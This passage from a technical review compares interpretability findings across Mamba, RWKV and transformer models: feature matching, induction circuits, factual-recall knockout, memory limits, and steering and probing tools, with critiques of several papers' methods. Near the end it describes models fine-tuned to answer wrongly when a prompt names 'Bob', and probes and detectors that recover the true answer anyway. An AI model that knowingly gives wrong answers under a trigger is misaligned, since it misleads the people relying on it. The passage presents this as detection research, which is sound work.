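where a is positive. If f starts at 0.5 it rises towards 1, and if it starts at −0.5 it falls towards −1, so the second token ends up pointing in the same direction as the first or in the opposite one. They prove a similar result for longer texts, assuming that all channels share one rule for Δ and one decay rate, and that the matrix combining B and C is symmetric. Falcon-Mamba's channels have their own step sizes and decay rates, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

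The theory also doesn't fully explain the measured sink. Once all the tokens point in the same direction, they have the same Δ and match each other equally well, so only decay distinguishes their weights. The most recent token would then receive the most weight and the first token the least. The clustering the theory predicts therefore differs from the concentration of hidden attention on the first token, and Falcon-Mamba may have one without the other. Applying both sink criteria to the same channels, then ablating the channels each selects, would show which criterion better identifies the channels the model depends on.

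## Features, circuits and stored facts compared across architectures

A transformer and a Mamba model may do the same specialised job with different kinds of unit. Matching neurons to channels one by one would miss this, so several studies instead compare the features that an autoencoder finds in each model, the steps by which each model continues a repeated pattern, or the tokens from which it retrieves a fact.

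### Matching learned features

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which have the same width, tokenizer and training data. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, each with 24,576 latents. They then ran both models on a million tokens and scored each Pythia latent i by its best match in Mamba:

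score_i = max over j of correlation(activations of i, activations of Mamba latent j)

Here j runs over the latents of all 24 Mamba layers. Multiplying a latent's activations by a positive constant does not change the correlation, so the score passes the rescaling test.

The table gives a lower and an upper reference point for the score. The lower one is needed because the best of 589,824 candidates will correlate somewhat with almost anything, and the upper one because even two autoencoders trained on the same model learn somewhat different latents.

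| Where the match for each Pythia latent comes from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random autoencoder with the same size and sparsity | Below 0.2 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia trained from a different seed | 0.725 |
| Second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |

Mamba's score is 0.319 below a perfect match. Retraining only the autoencoder lowers the score by 0.194, retraining the language model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.044. Architecture seems to have the smallest effect, though the three effects may not be additive.

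The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers as Pythia, and so twice as many candidates as the retrained Pythia. Using only every second Mamba layer would remove this advantage.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test in other settings, and the gap between Mamba and a retrained Pythia stayed small:

| Setting | Match in Mamba | Match in retrained Pythia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
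| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.044 |
| Twice as many latents per autoencoder | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.032 |
| TopK autoencoders | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.037 |
| Program code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.055 |

The match was weaker for RWKV, another recurrent architecture. Pythia's latents scored 0.61 on average when matched to RWKV's, and RWKV's scored 0.49 on average when matched to Pythia's.

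Matching latents also tend to appear at similar relative depths. The best match for a latent in Pythia's layer 4 is most often near layer 8 of Mamba, which has twice as many layers.

Most scores near 1 come from simple latents that respond to a single token. Latents for broader themes usually score between 0.3 and 0.8, and those that score below 0.2 mostly have no clear pattern. The average score therefore depends partly on how many simple latents the autoencoders learn. The residual stream can also carry one feature through many layers, so the same token detector may count several times.

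The evidence on complexity comes mainly from ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Human experts also rated 64 latents, and GPT-4o's ratings explained only 29% of the variation in the experts' ratings of complexity and 17% in their ratings of how consistent a latent's pattern is. The examples make the trend plausible, but the ratings are a weak guide to any one latent.

Single neurons matched far less well. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia's feed-forward neurons with Mamba's SiLU outputs and found an average score of 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline. They conclude that comparing individual neurons across architectures is uninformative. However, they give no score for neurons in a retrained Pythia, and Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1% to 5% of neurons recur even between retrained copies of one transformer. Mamba's closest counterpart to neurons is also its gated channel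 outputs, which Wang and colleagues didn't use. The low score may therefore have little to do with architecture.

A latent can have a low score even if the other model has the same feature. Two latents can be active on exactly the same tokens but with different strengths, which lowers their correlation. For this reason, Wang and colleagues did not identify any feature as specific to one architecture. Mohan and colleagues reported that 5% of features were transferable, but they used a different measure and had no retrained model for comparison, so the two results don't directly conflict.

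Counting only whether each latent is active avoids the problem of strength but creates another. The table shows two invented pairs of latents on 10,000 tokens.

| First latent | Second latent | Correlation | Jaccard overlap of active tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on 50 tokens, 1 on 50 others | 1 on the first 50, 4 on the others | 0.47 | 1 |
| 5 on 100 tokens | 5 on the same 100, 0.1 on 900 others | Nearly 1 | 0.1 |

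Correlation understates the agreement in the first pair, and Jaccard overlap understates it in the second because it gives very weak activity the same weight as a strong response. Reporting both measures would show which kind of disagreement is present.

### A claim of near-complete alignment

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) reported in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* that 99.98% of Mamba's latents align with a latent in Pythia, as measured by Jaccard overlap. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of 12,288 Mamba latents, they took the highest overlap with any of 32,768 Pythia latents, counting a latent as active whenever its value was above zero.

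The best matches ranged only from 0.234 to 0.411. Nagaraj and colleagues call a latent aligned if its best match is above 0.35, a cut-off they chose after seeing this range. If two latents are active equally often, an overlap of 0.35 means that each is active on 52% of the tokens where the other is active, and an overlap of 0.411 raises this to only 58%. These figures don't support the paper's description of the two models as virtually identical.

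They also look surprising given the results of Wang and colleagues, who found a match with a correlation above 0.95 for over a quarter of Pythia's latents. If both models have clean detectors for single tokens, some pairs should have a Jaccard overlap close to 1. No pair does, but many weak activations could explain this.

Frequent activity could also produce the reported overlaps by chance. If two unrelated latents are active on shares p and q of tokens, the expected overlap is about

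J = pq / (p + q − pq)

When both are active on 1% of tokens, J is 0.005. When both are active on 52%, J is 0.35, which is enough to count as aligned. A Pythia latent active on every token would have an overlap of exactly p with any Mamba latent active on a fraction p of tokens, so it alone could give every Mamba latent active on 38% of tokens a best match of 0.38. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often the latents are active, so this remains a possibility.

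The size of the Pythia dictionary makes a chance match more likely. Suppose each unrelated Pythia latent has a probability of 1 in 10,000 of exceeding the cut-off. With n independent candidates, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

This gives 71% for 12,288 candidates and 96% for 32,768. In this example, both dictionaries contain only unrelated latents, but the larger one appears to align much better.

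A simple control is to shift one model's record of activations by, say, 100,000 tokens before searching for the best matches. Each latent stays active just as often and in the same bursts, but the two records no longer refer to the same text, so the resulting score is the level to expect by chance. The experimenter should also count how many different Pythia latents are best matches, because one latent that matches thousands of others is probably just active very often.

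The unequal dictionaries also complicate Nagaraj and colleagues' suggestion that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting features. In their main example, a Mamba latent responds to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish title, while its best match in Pythia responds to line breaks after times in tables. An autoencoder with fewer latents has to combine more features whatever model it is trained on, and Mamba's had 16 latents per residual-stream coordinate while Pythia's had 64. They acknowledge this problem and present the example as a hypothesis. Training autoencoders of equal size on both models would test it.

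### Continuing a repeated pattern

Features show what information a model represents, but two models could represent the same information and process it differently. A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out one calculation. The best-studied example in transformers is induction, in which the model predicts B after A because A B appeared earlier in the text.

When token A is followed by token B and A later appears again, transformers mainly use two attention heads to predict B. The first head attends from B to the token before it, so that B's vector also records that A came before it. When A appears again, the second head, called an induction head, uses this record to find B and raise its score as the next token.

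Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for the equivalent in Mamba-130M. This method runs the model on an original text and an altered one, then inserts part of the altered run's activity into the original run so that the change affects the output only along chosen paths. Their sequences were random, with the two appearances of A 8 to 128 tokens apart. The table shows how much each replacement changed B's score before softmax, as a range across these distances.

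| Part replaced | Token altered | Change in B's score |
|---|---|---|
| State in layer 17, just before the second A | B | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| State in layer 20, just before the second A | B | −0.7 to −2.0 |
| Input to layer 17's recurrence at B | B | About 0 |
| Input to layer 17's recurrence at the token after B | B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution at B | B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution at the first A | A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

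Layer 17 clearly matters, since a fall of 8 divides the odds of B relative to any unaffected token by about 3,000. Layer 20, which Mohan and colleagues describe as a bottleneck, has a much smaller effect. Layer 12 also contributes when the repeats are far apart, with the score falling by about 2 at distances of 64 and 128.

Suppose the text contains "copper kettle stood" and later repeats "copper". The convolution in layer 17 covers the current token and the three before it, so at "stood" it can combine "copper" and "kettle". The recurrence writes this combination into its state, and when "copper" appears again, the model reads "kettle" from that state.

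The convolution could have done this at "kettle", where both words are already within its window. Wang and colleagues don't know why the information enters one position later. They saw the same shift in a second task, where the model must complete text such as "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to" with "Brandon". Replacing the input to the recurrence changed the relative scores of the two names only when the replacement was made at the token after a name.

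Both architectures link A with B and look up the link later, but they use different units. A transformer uses attention heads in two layers, whereas Mamba mostly uses the convolution and state of one layer. Searching Mamba's hidden attention for a head that attends to the previous token would probably find nothing, because hidden attention leaves out the convolution. Blocking the hidden attention from "kettle" to the second "copper" would also have little effect, because the information enters the state at "stood".

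The experiment identifies a layer but does not isolate a specialised unit within it. Layer 17 has 1,536 channels, each with 16 state coordinates, and path patching replaced all of them together. Ablating channels separately and in groups would show whether a few of them account for most of the layer's effect. Wang and colleagues describe the similarity between the two circuits as qualitative because they had no measure of it.

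### Where models take facts from

Another way to compare architectures is to block the flow of information between particular tokens. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, using factual sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The subject is "Beats Music", the relation is "is owned by", and the model has to name the owner after the last token.

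The study adapted attention knockout, a method from transformers. It set the attention weight from one token to another to zero in several consecutive layers, usually nine, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. In Mamba, it set the corresponding hidden attention weights to zero. All models answered the same 672 sentences correctly before the intervention.

| Source of the blocked information | Transformers | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
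|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Large fall in the later middle layers | Large fall in the later middle layers | Large fall in the later middle layers |
| Relation | Large fall in early layers (GPT-2) | Fall, then rise, in later layers | Fall, then rise, in later layers |
| First token | Clear effect in nearly all models | Little effect | Little effect |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Fall, then sharp rise, in later layers | Little effect |

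The subject result is the best evidence that a finding recurs across architectures. It held in GPT-2, Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon-Mamba and both versions of Mamba, and at several model sizes. The nine-layer window covers 37.5% of Mamba-130M's layers, so the effect is less precisely located there than in larger models.

Mamba's dependence on relation tokens may partly result from the one-position shift. If information about "Music" enters the state at "is", blocking "is" removes information about the subject as well as the relation. Endy and colleagues point out that knockout can't explain the role of the convolution. Blocking the first relation token separately from the rest would help test this.

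The first-token result also needs care when comparing architectures, because the same intervention can change more in a transformer than in Mamba. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token and 0.1 to the others. If the experimenter blocks the first token before softmax, the weights on the others grow tenfold, because softmax makes the remaining weights sum to 1. Mamba has no softmax, so its other weights stay the same. Endy and colleagues describe the method as zeroing the weights, which would avoid this rescaling if done after softmax. A comparison of architectures should state whether the intervention was applied before or after softmax.

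Nguyen and colleagues found that many channels in Falcon-Mamba give the first token a large hidden attention weight, yet blocking that token's direct path to the answer hardly affects factual recall. This is another case in which units respond strongly to an input but the model's output does not depend on it to the same degree. Both results can hold because a heavily weighted token may still carry little useful information about the fact.

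Blocking the last token's path to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues don't explain this result. The intervention may raise the probability of whichever answer the model already ranks highest. That would look like better recall, because the test used only sentences that the model answers correctly. Repeating the test on sentences the model gets wrong would distinguish this effect from a real improvement in recall.

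*Mamba Knockout* also tested whether particular channels carry the facts. It sorted the channels by the decay rates in their weights and blocked the path from the subject to the last token in one third of them at a time. Blocking the slowest-decaying third had almost the same effect as blocking all channels, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect.

This criterion uses only a Mamba model's weights to find units a task depends on, which is rare. But part of the result follows from arithmetic, because fast channels can hardly carry a subject across a sentence, whatever they have learned. With Δ = 0.1 at every token, a coordinate with A = −1 keeps 37% of its content after ten tokens, while one with A = −16 keeps about a ten-millionth. The experiment also didn't test a random third of the channels for comparison, and it ignored Δ, which can make a channel's memory much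 longer or shorter than A suggests.

Endy and colleagues suggest that developers could safely prune the fast channels. But their experiment blocked only the path from the subject to the last token and left the channels otherwise intact. Pruning would remove all of the channels' output, including any information about nearby words, so it would need to be tested separately.

An earlier study by Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used a broader form of blocking in Mamba-1. It cut the flow of information from one token to all later tokens, rather than to one chosen token. According to Endy and colleagues, Sharma's team thought finer blocking might be difficult, partly because of the convolution. The broader form tests whether a token matters at all, while the narrower one tests whether its information goes directly to the last token.

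### Retrieving earlier text

Induction is a simple form of retrieval, in which a model finds something earlier in the text and uses it. An attention head can look up any earlier token directly, but a Mamba layer's fixed-size state may no longer contain it.

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, measured what Mamba's state retains. They ran a text through Mamba, gave the final state to a second Mamba model, and trained that model to reproduce the text. This autoencoder reconstructs text, unlike the sparse autoencoders above, which reconstruct activations. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the reconstructions from Mamba-130M scored 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256 tokens.

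Some kinds of token were lost more often than others. In news texts of 256 tokens, the reconstructions from Mamba-130M omitted 50.8% of numbers, compared with 22.7% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The reconstructions also often omitted the names of organisations. Hossain and colleagues found that the kinds of token most often lost tend to be those whose individual tokens are rare in Mamba's training data.

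These losses probably don't come from a shortage of space. A text of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most about 4,000 bits to record, while Mamba-130M's recurrent state holds 24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824 numbers. The results show what a trained Mamba keeps in a form that this decoder can recover, and a better decoder might recover more.

A search for retrieval units in Mamba should therefore start from texts on which the intact model succeeds, as Jiang and Zhang's retrieval test did. If the model never stored a number in its state in usable form, ablating the units that would read it changes nothing, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that those units play no part in retrieval.

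Retrieval in hybrid models may depend on the attention layers alone. Nazari and Rusch halved the recurrent states of Qwen3.5 9B, a hybrid, and the model still retrieved every hidden fact. The model therefore didn't need the removed half for this test, but the remaining half may still have contributed.

An experimenter would have to disable the attention heads and the recurrent memory, each alone and both together, to distinguish the possibilities. The table shows the expected success rates in three idealised cases.

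| Disabled parts | Attention retrieves alone | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention heads used for retrieval | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Recurrent memory | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Disabling only the attention heads can't distinguish the first case from the second. For example, if recurrent layers combine a name with its description and attention then copies the result to the end of the text, removing the heads would stop retrieval completely, even though the recurrent layers performed the first step. Disabling only the recurrent memory wouldn't reveal its role in the third case, because attention could compensate.

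Each condition also needs random controls of equal size and a measure of loss on ordinary text, because clearing a hybrid model's recurrent memory may damage everything it does.

### When a tool works on both architectures

Tools developed for transformers can work on a recurrent model even if it shares no specialised units with a transformer. Paulo and colleagues tested three such tools, mostly on Mamba and RWKV.

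Each steering vector is the average difference in activity between answers that show a behaviour, such as making up facts, and answers that don't. Adding the vector to the residual stream changed the probability of the targeted behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba 2.8B and at most 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text. Steering had little effect on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in either model. Of the two larger models, RWKV-v5 7B responded less strongly than Llama 2 7B on some behaviours, but more consistently.

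These comparisons use the layer where steering worked best in each model. A model with more layers has more chances to produce a high maximum, which is the same problem that larger dictionaries cause in feature matching. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring the effect on another would give a fairer estimate.

Steering through the recurrent state also worked, but changing both the state and the residual stream usually had only a slightly larger effect than changing just one. Paulo and colleagues suggest that changing the residual stream already alters the state in later steps.

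The second tool, the tuned lens, reads a prediction from an intermediate layer of a model. It applies a learned linear transformation to the residual stream at that layer, then uses the model's final normalisation and output matrix to turn the result into word probabilities. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth.

Mamba's early layers were an exception, with worse predictions than the other models' layers at the same relative depth. Mamba uses the same matrix to represent input words and to score output words, so reading an early layer tends to return the current word instead of the next one. Anyone who labels early Mamba units by the words their output vectors make more likely could mistake this effect of the shared matrix for a specialised function.

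The third test used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

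| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The probes thus recovered the right answer fairly well even when the model gave the wrong one. Their scores varied widely between tasks, from about 0.97 in both models on one task to near chance in both on two others. For logistic regression on contrasting pairs of answers, the main table lists BTLM at 0.52, but its detailed results average 0.71, so Mamba's large apparent advantage on that probe is probably an error. The study did not test probes on RWKV.

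A related detector, which uses unusual probe outputs to identify "Bob" prompts, worked slightly less well in Mamba (scores of 0.76 to 0.82) than in BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

The tuned lens, the probes and the main form of steering all use the residual stream, which every model in these tests has. They depend on the total that a model's units have added to the stream, and different sets of units can produce the same total. Suppose one neuron in a transformer adds the vector (2, 0), while two channels in a Mamba model add (1, 1) and (1, −1), which also sum to (2, 0). A probe that reads the first coordinate returns 2 for both models, and adding a steering vector of (1, 0) raises that reading to 3.

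Ablating the transformer's neuron removes the whole signal, whereas ablating either Mamba channel leaves half of it and also changes the second coordinate. The same limit applies to matched SAE latents, because Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream. A high matching score shows that both models represent similar information in the residual stream, but the experimenter still has to trace that information to the neurons, heads or channels that produce it.
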